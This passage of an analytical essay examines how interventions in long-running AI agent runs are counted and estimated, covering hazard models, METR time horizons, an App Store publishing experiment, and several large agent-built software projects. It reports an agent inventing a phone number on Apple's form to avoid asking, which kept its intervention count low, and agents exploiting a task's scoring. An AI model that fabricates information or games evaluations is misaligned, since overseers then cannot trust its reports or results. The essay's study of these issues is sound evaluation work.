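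Tuning the harness on trial runs is harder to judge, because it's good engineering. Kapoor and colleagues made two dry runs before their App Store experiment to find and fix bugs in the harness, and they recommend that others do the same. Their dry runs left out Apple's submission and review process, so the agent first encountered it in the real run. If a team instead rehearses the whole task and removes each obstacle as it appears, a clean final run shows that the tuned harness can handle that task, but a new task may contain obstacles the team hasn't removed. Testing the finished harness on a task its builders haven't seen would show how much of the improvement carries over.

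### Does the risk stay constant during a run?

The rule of three for hours assumes that an intervention is as likely in the last hour of a run as in the first. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, the hazard is the chance of failure in the next moment, given that nothing has failed yet. If the hazard is a constant λ, the chance of getting through a period T without a failure is exp(−λT).

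In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied this model to agents. He used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software, and measured each task's length by how long people needed to complete it. His hazard describes failures rather than interventions, and is the chance of failing the task per minute of human working time, not per minute the agent runs.

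If an agent's risk of failing stays constant throughout a task, the agent has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and to succeed 99% of the time, about a seventieth as long. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The model predicts 19 minutes for 80% success, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better than the model predicts. They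 succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k for how the hazard changes:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and s sets the scale. If k is 1 the hazard is constant, if k is below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1 it rises. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, the two models predict:

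| Length of task | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve but gives a task length twenty times as long for 99% success. He concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

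Such curves can also suggest a falling hazard when the hazard of every task is constant, as Ord had already noted in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 2 per hour. At the start, the average hazard is 1.05. After an hour, most attempts at hard tasks have failed, so most of the remaining attempts are at easy ones, and the average has fallen to 0.35.

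*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's can't distinguish between these explanations, and proposes using repeated runs to do so. If a task of length t has a constant hazard λ, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is exp(−λt) × exp(−λt), or exp(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run would succeed if the task were twice as long. So with constant hazards, two runs at a one-hour task should both succeed about as often, on average, as one run at a two-hour task. If both runs succeed more often than that, the hazard can't be constant or falling throughout.

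In METR's data, Zhao found no model with a clearly falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the results ruled out a constant or falling average hazard. In the newer release, they ruled this out for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on and excluded those with estimated lengths. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If it isn't, k could be above 1 because tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Zhao's results undermine the evidence for a falling hazard more than they establish a rising one.

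A more direct test is to vary the length of the same kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with generated decision-making tasks and 10,664 recorded runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell as expected from a constant chance of failure per step. In the others, the agent was nearly perfect up to a certain length, and its success rate then collapsed. But the study compared the constant-chance curve only with a threshold and a straight line, so it didn't test whether the chance of failure per step gradually rises or falls. Its tasks also weren't software projects.

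A constant hazard seems reasonable as a working assumption, but not for long extrapolations. If it holds, one clean 25-hour run and 25 clean one-hour runs are equally good evidence about the hourly rate of intervention. If the hazard falls during a run, most interventions come early, and the 25-hour run tested only one early period. If it rises, because mistakes pile up or the agent loses track of its instructions, the one-hour runs all ended before the hours when intervention is most likely.

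### Runs and interventions that come in groups

The bounds also assume that runs are independent. If the outcomes have nothing in common except the page itself, ten clean runs of the tennis club's page support a success rate of at least 74% on that page. They are much weaker evidence about other small applications, because all ten runs share whatever makes this page easy to build.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They call the assumption that all runs are independent "certainly wrong", but add that METR's curves may still be right. Zhao reports that they found an agent's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Their model gives each agent-task pair its own success rate, which makes repeated runs resemble each other. Under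 that kind of model, with an invented correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same task, ten clean runs of one task support a lower bound of only 44% on the average success rate across similar tasks. If the correlation is perfect, ten runs provide no more evidence than one, and the bound falls back to 5%.

Runs launched together may also share a network fault or an overloaded server. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear difference. But the test would usually have missed a modest correlation, so the result is only weak evidence that runs in a batch are independent.

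Interventions within a run can cluster too. When an agent misunderstands the request, someone may have to correct it three times in ten minutes and then not again all day. If each problem leads to three interventions on average, a 25-hour run with no interventions puts an upper bound of 0.12 per hour on the rate of problems, but 0.36 per hour on the rate of interventions, or about one every three hours.

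In the self-driving data, Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly disengagements varied about twice as much as random timing would produce, and Pony AI's three times as much. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but after allowing for the extra variation, the researchers could not distinguish that trend from no change. A software team that compares its interventions this month with last month's could mistake the same kind of variation for a trend.

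The same paper warns against estimating a whole system's success rate by multiplying those of its components. If each of a pipeline's seven stages succeeds 95% of the time, multiplication gives 70%. But if the stages always fail together, perhaps because the same model runs all of them and has misread the request, the pipeline succeeds 95% of the time. If no two stages ever fail in the same run, it succeeds 65% of the time. Complete runs are needed to find out which figure is closest.

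Pan and colleagues also point out that reliability evidence goes out of date when the model or its tools change. A team that needs months to collect 59 clean runs will probably have updated the model or the harness in that time, so its early runs may no longer show how reliable the current pipeline is.

### The case for running it once

Many evaluators who report a single run aren't trying to estimate a success rate. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations can look unscientific, but they want to know what agents can achieve under favourable conditions, because a capability that is expensive and unreliable today may soon be widespread. One success refutes the claim that no agent can do the task. Objections about selection are therefore much weaker, since a success on the tenth attempt still shows that an agent can do it. Objections to trial runs are also much weaker, as are objections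 to some kinds of human help, such as solving a captcha for the agent, which removes an obstacle the evaluators weren't interested in.

Even a low success rate may be enough to justify an early warning. If nine out of ten spam submissions to an app store failed, a thousand attempts would still put a hundred apps in the store. An operator that waited for 59 clean runs before preparing would be too late. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it.

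Repetition is also expensive. The run cost about $1,000, and a C compiler that Anthropic's agents built cost about $20,000. At those prices, 59 runs would cost about $59,000 for the first project and nearly $1.2 million for the compiler. Benchmarks can be run many times because their tasks are short and a program can grade them, but such tasks leave out much of what makes real projects difficult. A single long run produces a detailed log, which can show where the agent got stuck and how it recovered.

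Cost is a good argument for doing single runs, but some parts of a run cost much less than others. Building and submitting the app took only about $25 of the $1,000, and the agent spent most of the rest checking whether Apple had approved it. Repeating the build and submission twenty times would have cost about $500. This would have given some idea of how often the agent can build and submit an app without help, though not of how often Apple approves the result.

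An existence proof can also fail for reasons unrelated to sample size. The success may not be real, for instance because the software passes its tests but doesn't work. A person may have supplied the difficult part, or the agent may have found a finished solution online, in which case it might not manage a task nobody has solved before. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the last two problems. They also say that single runs are no use for comparing agents, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between agents.

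### Can, usually does, does without supervision

Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about the agent-built compiler and a similar browser project partly because the people running those projects didn't clearly state what they were measuring. The same run can be strong evidence that agents can work productively for days but weak evidence that they produce software people can use.

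To show that an agent can do a task, a report must include one real success and an honest account of the help the agent received. The number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether the claim is true, but it helps a reader judge how soon the capability will matter.

"The agent usually does this" is a claim about a rate. If "usually" means more than half the time, five successes in five runs are enough to support the claim at the 95% confidence level, and so are seven in eight. These figures hold only if the team decides in advance how many runs to make and counts all of them. If the claim is about a kind of application rather than one page for one club, the runs need to cover different applications of that kind.

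To claim that an agent does a task without supervision, a team needs more than a high rate of runs without interventions, since the rate can also be high because nobody was checking. The team has to count only runs whose results somebody has checked. Even after 59 clean and carefully checked runs, up to 5% of future runs could still go wrong. For a team that releases a hundred applications a month, that could mean five bad ones with nobody there to stop them. The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would do. A tennis club might accept this risk for its booking page, but a bank would want hundreds of clean runs first, or would keep a person watching.

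## Reports of single runs: an App Store release, a browser, a compiler

Publishing an iPhone app takes a lot of work after the code is finished. The developer has to put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in compliance forms, supply screenshots and a description, and obtain signing certificates, which prove to Apple who built the app. Apple's reviewers then accept the app or send it back with objections. In their App Store experiment, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could do all of this. They asked for a simple app because they were less interested in the code, and the agent made one for breathing exercises.

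The experiment was the first in a series called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 working in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that can run for days and operate a web browser. The headline result was that the agent published the app with only one avoidable intervention. Kapoor and colleagues gave the total number of interventions, five, in a footnote to the April 2026 essay announcing the result, and moved it into the main text of the paper that followed in May.

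### What the App Store run involved

Before the run, the researchers set up a virtual Mac with very broad permissions for the agent, a system to log everything the agent did, and accounts with Google, GitHub and Apple. They estimate this took eight person-hours and about $50 in model fees. Their breakdown of the time covers the machine, the logging and the accounts, but not fixing the bugs found in the two dry runs, so the setup may have taken longer.

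The agent then needed 45 minutes to write the app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple took ten days to approve it. Throughout the wait, the harness woke the agent every five minutes to check for news, about 2,900 times if it kept to the schedule. These checks account for nearly all of the run's $1,000 cost.

The run would have cost far more if the agent hadn't changed its method partway through. Without being told to save money, it handed the checks to subagents, which didn't have to reread the task's whole history each time, and began keeping shorter daily notes. This cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at $35 an hour would have cost $8,400, and somebody would presumably have stepped in to stop the spending. An intervention count doesn't explicitly record that the agent avoided this.

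The published app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers still approved it without objections, so the run didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection, where it might easily have needed help.

### The five interventions

The researchers had planned to separate interventions that no agent could have avoided from those that reflected the agent's own limitations. They put four of the five in the unavoidable group:

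| What a person did | Why Kapoor and colleagues did or didn't count it | Could a better agent or harness have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the public release | Not counted: Apple's policy | No |
| Dealt with a two-factor login dialog | Not counted: Apple blocks software from doing it | Not the dialog, but perhaps the login that caused it |
| Logged in to the Apple developer account | Not counted: a requirement of Apple's or a flaw in the setup | Unclear |
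| Restarted OpenClaw after a crash | Not counted: infrastructure | Yes |
| Helped the agent when it couldn't find its credentials | Counted: the agent's own limitation | Yes |

The release is the easiest to exclude, because a more capable agent would also have had to ask for approval. The researchers say Apple's policy requires a person to approve an app's publication, and they told the agent to ask them before publishing.

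The case for excluding the two-factor dialog is nearly as good. Two-factor authentication makes the user confirm a login separately, and Apple's software deliberately ignores clicks on such dialogs that come from other programs. But the number of dialogs depends partly on how often the agent logs in. Later in the run, the agent checked the app's status with an API key, a long password meant for programs, and didn't need to log in. If the harness had directed it to use the key from the start, it might have seen the dialog less often.

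The login itself is harder to judge. The essay's footnote mentions it separately, but the paper's appendix attributes the four excluded interventions to only the crash, the release and the two-factor dialogs. In the dry runs, the agent had used the browser to log in to App Store Connect, Apple's website for developers. So the agent may have needed a person only for the two-factor dialog, in which case the login and the dialog are the same obstacle. If it had trouble with the rest of the login, a better agent might have managed alone.

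One reason to count the crash is that the researchers left OpenClaw close to its default settings so that the results would reflect what a typical user could expect, and a typical user would also have had to restart it. They also wanted to evaluate OpenClaw as a harness, so although the model didn't cause the crash, it was a failure of the combination of model and harness they were testing. A small program that restarts OpenClaw whenever it stops would probably have made the intervention unnecessary.

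The intervention they did count happened during the ten-day wait. The agent couldn't find the developer account's login details, which the team had given it earlier, and asked for help. A team member suggested using those details again and going through the two-factor step. The agent briefly searched its memory and, without trying to log in, found the API key where it was supposed to be. Kapoor and colleagues see this as a memory-management problem rather than a gap in capability, because the agent knew how to authenticate and recovered once prompted. That distinction is fair when measuring what the model can do at its best, but an agent that loses track of its login details during a ten-day run still needs a person on call.

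Between one and three of the five interventions were avoidable, depending on how one judges the crash and the login. Counting only one suits a test of capability under favourable conditions. A company that wants to know how often its staff would have to attend to the agent should count all five, since somebody had to be available each time.

### The question the agent didn't ask

Apple's review form asks for a phone number. The agent made up a plausible one, from the numbers reserved for fiction, instead of asking the team. The app passed review. A team member checked the agent's progress every day, but nobody noticed the made-up number until the researchers went through the logs later.

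If the agent had asked, as it should have, the total would have been six interventions, so its mistake lowered the count. In the terms of *Learning When and How to Intervene*, this called for a hard pause, because the agent couldn't know which number the team wanted to give Apple.

The researchers' instructions may have contributed. They told the agent that they were evaluating it and would judge it on how often it needed avoidable human input, although it could hand over some obstacles, such as captchas. They worried that without this explanation the agent would avoid asking for help even when it should, leading them to underestimate what it could do. But the instructions also gave the agent a reason to guess instead of asking when it wasn't sure whether a question counted as needless. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framing may have encouraged the agent to minimize visible requests.

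There was no second run without the instruction, so nobody can tell how much difference it made. The agent might have invented the number anyway, given Pochampally's finding that models consult the user less when they carry out a task than when they only judge a proposed action. The instruction didn't stop the agent from asking about the credentials, possibly because it couldn't continue without them, whereas the form accepted any plausible number. If agents generally ask when they are stuck and guess when a guess will get them through, a count of their requests will miss many of the moments when a person should have decided.

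### One run, nine rates

The same five interventions produce very different rates, depending on which ones count and what one divides them by:

| Unit | Headline count (1) | With the crash (2) | All interventions (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per app | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Per hour of building and submitting | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Per elapsed day | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A rate of 6.7 per hour is 1,600 times as high as a rate of 0.1 per day, yet both describe this run.

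Neither unit of time fits the App Store run well. The 45 minutes of building and submitting leave out the wait for Apple, but the agent lost track of its credentials during that wait, and the release came after it. A rate based on the 45 minutes would therefore count interventions that happened outside them. The number of elapsed days depended on Apple's queue. If Apple had answered after two days instead of ten and the same five interventions had occurred, the rate per day would have been five times as high, although the agent would have done no worse. Still, the agent had to remember how to check on the app throughout the ten-day wait, and it failed to do so.

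The count per app avoids both problems and is closest to what the researchers set out to learn. It doesn't show how much help the agent would need with many apps, partly because a single run is weak evidence of an average. The app-store spammers that Kapoor and colleagues warn about would do the setup only once, and eight hours spread over a thousand apps is about half a minute each. But at five interventions per app, a thousand apps would need 5,000. A spammer could probably avoid many of these with API keys and a more stable harness, but would still have to approve each release if Apple requires it. Approval may take only a click, so the warning seems reasonable even though the pipeline would not be fully unattended.

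### Four larger builds

Kapoor and colleagues also surveyed ten earlier projects in which agents worked on long tasks, including four large software builds from January and February 2026. They found that almost every project lacked at least one of the following: a clear statement of what it was measuring, a record of interventions, public logs, or an account of its cost alongside what the agents achieved. They describe the human role in each project in a word or two. People did only setup in five projects, monitored the agents in two, collaborated with them in two, and had a mixed role in one. These labels allow a rough comparison, but they don't show how much setup people did or how often the people monitoring stepped in.

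In the mixed project, researchers asked two coding agents to train a language model to work as a general-purpose computer. When the agents worked alone, both failed and produced solutions that exploited the task's scoring. With human guidance, one of them succeeded. A report on only the successful attempt wouldn't tell readers much about the agent unless it described the guidance in detail.

FastRender, the build with the most code, is a web browser that agents wrote from scratch at Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes running hundreds of agents at once on a single project, where they wrote over a million lines of code.

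Much of the human contribution lay in organising the agents. Kapoor and colleagues report that the whole swarm was only as effective as two or three agents when it had no hierarchy. According to Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Cursor settled on an arrangement in which planners and sub-planners created tasks and workers carried them out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was complete.

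Like the stand-in user in the translation project, the judge kept the number of interventions down whether or not it judged well. People changed the organisation because something wasn't working. That change was setup work if they made it before the run and a major intervention if they made it during the run. Kapoor and colleagues class the human role as setup only, which fits a change made before the run.

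Descriptions of the project's size differ too. Lin writes that agents ran for weeks and used trillions of tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Kapoor and colleagues give one week, about three billion tokens, and a cost between $10,000 and $50,000. Willison mentions thousands of agents, not hundreds, in the headline of his interview with Lin, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). Lin's totals may include other projects, since his post covered more than FastRender, and there may have been thousands of agents over the whole project but only hundreds at any one time. The choice of token total could change the number of interventions per token by a factor of several hundred.

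After the release, one user reported that the code failed to build, with 32 errors, and that there was no stable version. Willison managed to try the browser and published screenshots. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that it could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary use. Anyone who wanted to use it as their browser would therefore have had to do a lot of repair work, which a description of the agents' week does not include.

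**The C compiler.** Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a run at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler for the C language, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can carry out. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three families of processors. Carlini describes the agents in such teams as working without active human intervention.

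"Active" is open to interpretation, and Kapoor and colleagues class his role as monitoring. *Link* (2026), a short blog summary, points out that before the run he also had to design and build the tests, the working environment and the feedback that let the agents continue without him. The project's $20,000 cost covered only the use of the model, not his time. The same summary mentions limitations that he wasn't able to fix, which suggests that he tried. Any requests he made to the agents to fix them were interventions if he made them during the two-week run, and repair work or the start of another run if he made them afterwards.

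The compiler result also depends heavily on what counts as a run. If nobody intervened, the project was one clean run, or nearly 2,000 if each session counts separately. With the larger count, the formula for independent runs would put the success rate above 99%. That estimate isn't justified, because the sessions shared their code, tests and harness, and the project's success doesn't mean that every session succeeded.

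Outsiders' reports on the compiler were mixed. The first complaint on the project's public page was that it couldn't compile "hello world", the one-line program that beginners write first. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Kapoor and colleagues report that the compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests written for GCC, an established C compiler, but was less efficient than GCC even with GCC's optimisations switched off. They also report that at around 100,000 lines, the agents' bug fixes began to break things that had worked. The good and bad reports don't contradict each other, because a compiler can pass thousands of difficult tests and still fail on a new user's machine.

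The trouble at 100,000 lines also shows a weakness of counting interventions in a long run. Agents that break one thing whenever they fix another can continue for days without asking for help, so the number of interventions per hour keeps falling even though the software isn't improving.

Derrick Choi of OpenAI had GPT-5.3 Codex build a design tool in the 25-hour run discussed in the last section. The model wrote 35,000 lines of code for about $200, working through a series of milestones and checking its work as it went. Kapoor and colleagues classify the human role as setup only.

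Choi's report describes how the agent handled planning, memory and checking, but Kapoor and colleagues found little in it about what the finished tool could and couldn't do, and no independent evaluation or live demonstration. The agent's own checks can't fully show whether the tool is good, because if the agent misunderstood what the tool should do, its checks may contain the same misunderstanding.

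**vinext.** Steve Faulkner, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, used Claude to recreate Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, on top of a tool called Vite. The work took about a week and $1,100 in model fees. Cloudflare reported that the result, vinext, covered 94% of the functions Next.js offers programmers, built websites 4.4 times as fast, and produced files 57% smaller.

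Kapoor and colleagues class this project as collaborative, so it was not an unattended run. If Faulkner directed the agent throughout, nearly every message he sent was an intervention, and counting them would mostly measure how he likes to work. The help from outside the project is more interesting. Commenters on the discussion site Hacker News identified security weaknesses and pointed out how much the agent relied on Vite and existing tests. The Next.js tests specify what a replacement must do and can be used to check whether it does. Faulkner's team didn't have to write them, but a team with a new idea for a framework would have to write its own tests or answer the agent's questions.

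The table puts these four builds next to the App Store run:

| Build | What people did | Result its makers reported | What others found or pointed out | What a count of interventions would depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Store app | Eight hours of setup, two dry runs, daily monitoring, five interventions | Published after one avoidable intervention | Apple approved it without objections | How one classes the crash and the login |
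| FastRender | Organised the agents into planners, workers and a judge | A browser with over a million lines of code | A user couldn't build it; Willison tried it and published screenshots | Whether the change of organisation came before or during the run |
| C compiler | Built the harness and tests, then monitored the agents | A compiler that can build Linux on three families of processors | "Hello world" didn't compile; Lattner was generally impressed | What "active" intervention means, and when Carlini tried to fix the limitations |
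| Design tool | Setup | 35,000 lines of code after 25 hours | Kapoor and colleagues found no independent evaluation | Whether anyone stepped in during the 25 hours |
| vinext | Worked with the agent for about a week | 94% coverage of Next.js | Security weaknesses, and heavy reliance on existing tests | How one separates collaboration from intervention |

The App Store run is the only one of the five with a published list of interventions that readers can dispute. This much more thorough documentation makes it look less autonomous than the design tool, which has only the label "setup only", so comparing the two runs doesn't mean much.

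### Qualcomm's one run per row

*AIPC*, the report on agents that convert AI models to run on Qualcomm's chips, gives a number of interventions for almost every run. It covers many short runs instead of one long one, and each row in its tables describes one run. Added together, the rows look like this:

| Model the agent converted | Runs | Runs with no interventions | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
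| ESRGAN (enlarges images) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| YOLOv8 (detects objects) | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| LPRNet (reads number plates) | 4 | 3 | 0, with no count for one run |
| YOLO26 (a newer object detector) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| YOLO-World (finds objects described in words) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 27 | 17 | 14 |

About 63% of the runs had no interventions, and the 26 runs with a count averaged 0.54. Interventions varied widely between tasks. YOLO26 accounts for fewer than a fifth of the runs but six of the 14 interventions. It needs to compute the remainder after a division, which Qualcomm's software doesn't support. The obvious replacement involves rounding down, which the software doesn't support either, so the agent has to find another way to compute the remainder. One agent did this in 12 minutes without help. Another, Qwen 3.5 Coder, needed help in all three of its YOLO26 runs, one of which lasted two hours.

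Qualcomm's engineers describe each row as an independent run from scratch, but their notes show that not every run was. In its third run on YOLO26, Qwen finished the task as intended only after someone enforced the prescribed procedure and Qwen consulted a solution by another agent, MiniMax 2.5. The row lists three interventions, but the borrowed solution also saved Qwen part of the work.

The treatment of failed attempts also varies. MiniMax's first run on LPRNet broke off and has its own row, with a dash instead of a count. Its second run has a zero and a note that it succeeded "after correction". If a person made that correction between the runs, it was not counted. When Qwen's first attempt at YOLO26 failed, the engineers recorded the failure and the human repair in the same row and counted one intervention. Under the method used for LPRNet, Qwen might have had one row with a dash and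 another with a zero.

The zeros also don't rule out human involvement. In the engineers' procedure, a person confirms at the start that the original model works and later checks the project's configuration before telling the agent to do the rest. Timing starts with the preparation of the model, so at least the first check seems to fall within the run. If a run that follows this procedure scores zero, the count must exclude both checks.

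A run can also go badly and still have an intervention count of zero. MiniMax took 113 minutes to convert YOLO-World without any interventions, while another agent, MiMo-V2-Pro, took 25 minutes. The engineers think MiniMax probably strayed from the prescribed workflow. Someone who noticed and corrected this might have saved an hour, but the intervention would have worsened MiniMax's score.

Seven of the 27 runs used agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that worked without asking for approval at each step. The engineers say they did not complete the full evaluation for these agents, so the five zeros among the seven cover less of the work than the other twelve zeros. The hardest models have no counts. With Whisper, which transcribes speech, part of the model often ended up running on the ordinary processor instead of the AI chip. For large language models, the engineers say their system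 can't yet finish the job reliably without a lot of human help.

They acknowledge these limits and present the numbers as observations from individual cases, not as a ranking of agents. They also argue that teams should review each intervention afterwards and decide whether to build the solution into the harness. They have done this for unsupported operations by adding a database of replacements to their software. Anyone who wants to see the original problems now has to remove the database first. With the database in place, the same agent may need less help with YOLO26 than the table suggests.

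## Repeated and controlled tests of how much help agents need

A single run can't show whether an agent needed help because of its design, the task or bad luck. Researchers separate these causes by running the same task several times, or by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same.

### The same task five times

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the same tasks five times each. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and file handling, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, they define outcome consistency as

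$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2\hat{p}_1 - 1)^2 + (2\hat{p}_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2\hat{p}_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

where T is the number of tasks and p̂<sub>t</sub> is the share of runs on task t that succeeded. (This is a corrected version; readers found a mistake in an early preprint.) A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

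Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of their runs. One always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds in four out of five runs on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. A team using the first agent can give the fifth kind of task to a person, but a team using the second has to check everything.

An agent that always fails also scores 1, and one that succeeds at random half the time will average 0.2 over five runs, not 0.

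Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, so agents that can solve a task often fail it on another attempt. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own failures. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more. The scoring may also contribute, because a weak model that fails a hard task on every attempt is scored as fully consistent on it.

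Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, though most handled simulated tool failures well. Some corrections may therefore depend on how a person phrased the request. The researchers asked each agent how confident it was in its result. Newer models' confidence matches their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA it separates failed runs from successful ones no better than older models' confidence did. A supervisor who checks only the runs in which the agent reports low confidence would miss many failures.

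Neither benchmark involves building software, and the researchers used only one harness for each.

### Half the time, or four times out of five

METR's time horizons show the same gap on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an agent completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the equivalent for tasks the agent completes 80% of the time. Both measure human working time, so an agent with a one-week horizon hasn't necessarily run for a week.

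According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of the task's length. One can write that curve as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h/4<sup>1/β</sup>. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 and 15 minutes imply a β of about 1, which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon. A team that wants four successes in five instead of one in two has to give that agent tasks a quarter as long.

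METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the week refers to the 50% horizon and the 80% horizon is still a quarter of that, the 80% horizon would be about ten hours. The two hazard models discussed earlier would give 13 hours if the hazard is constant and six if it falls with k = 0.6. These three estimates are extrapolations from the reported week, not METR's measurements.

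METR's report on the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), cautions in its title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. This was already a problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The update adds much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their human completion times as estimates.

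The tasks also differ from real work in ways that probably make them easier for agents to finish without help. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. The November update included some tasks that require more judgement, and agents did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real workplaces. It reports that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

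The horizons don't measure how much help an agent would need to succeed. At the 50% horizon, half the runs fail, but one hint might be enough to rescue some of them, while others might need a person to start the task over.

### Designing an agent that needs fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues used HITL load and TCR@k, the two measures they proposed, to test whether an agent's design affects how many approvals it needs. They compared four designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks in banking, travel, messaging and email. They ran each experiment five times and simulated the approvals instead of having a person give them.

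The simplest agent needs approval for every action with consequences, such as sending money. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, it needed 48.2 approvals. Adding a check that lets safe actions through cut this to 32.4 without changing the completion rate. The approval rule, rather than any mistake by the agent, had caused about a third of the original approvals.

The other two designs change how the agent works. FIDES, an earlier system, hides untrusted text from the planning model so the text can't influence the plan. Prudentia, the researchers' own design, also tells the model which actions will need approval and makes it plan before it looks at hidden text. Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a whole document.

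| Model | Load with FIDES | Load with Prudentia | Completed without approvals, FIDES | Completed without approvals, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

The headline result, that Prudentia cuts the load by up to 1.9 times, comes from o4-mini. In the appendix, the load fell by a factor of 5.7 with GPT-5 but tripled with GPT-4o, the only one of the four models that isn't a reasoning model. Prudentia completed more tasks with GPT-4o (61.4%, compared with 56.3%), and each extra success can add to the load, but it also completed fewer tasks without any approvals. The small improvement with o3-mini could be chance. The same design can therefore reduce or increase the need for help, depending on the model.

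Reducing approvals also required more computing. On the banking tasks, o4-mini received about six times as much input text with Prudentia as with FIDES and took more than twice as many turns.

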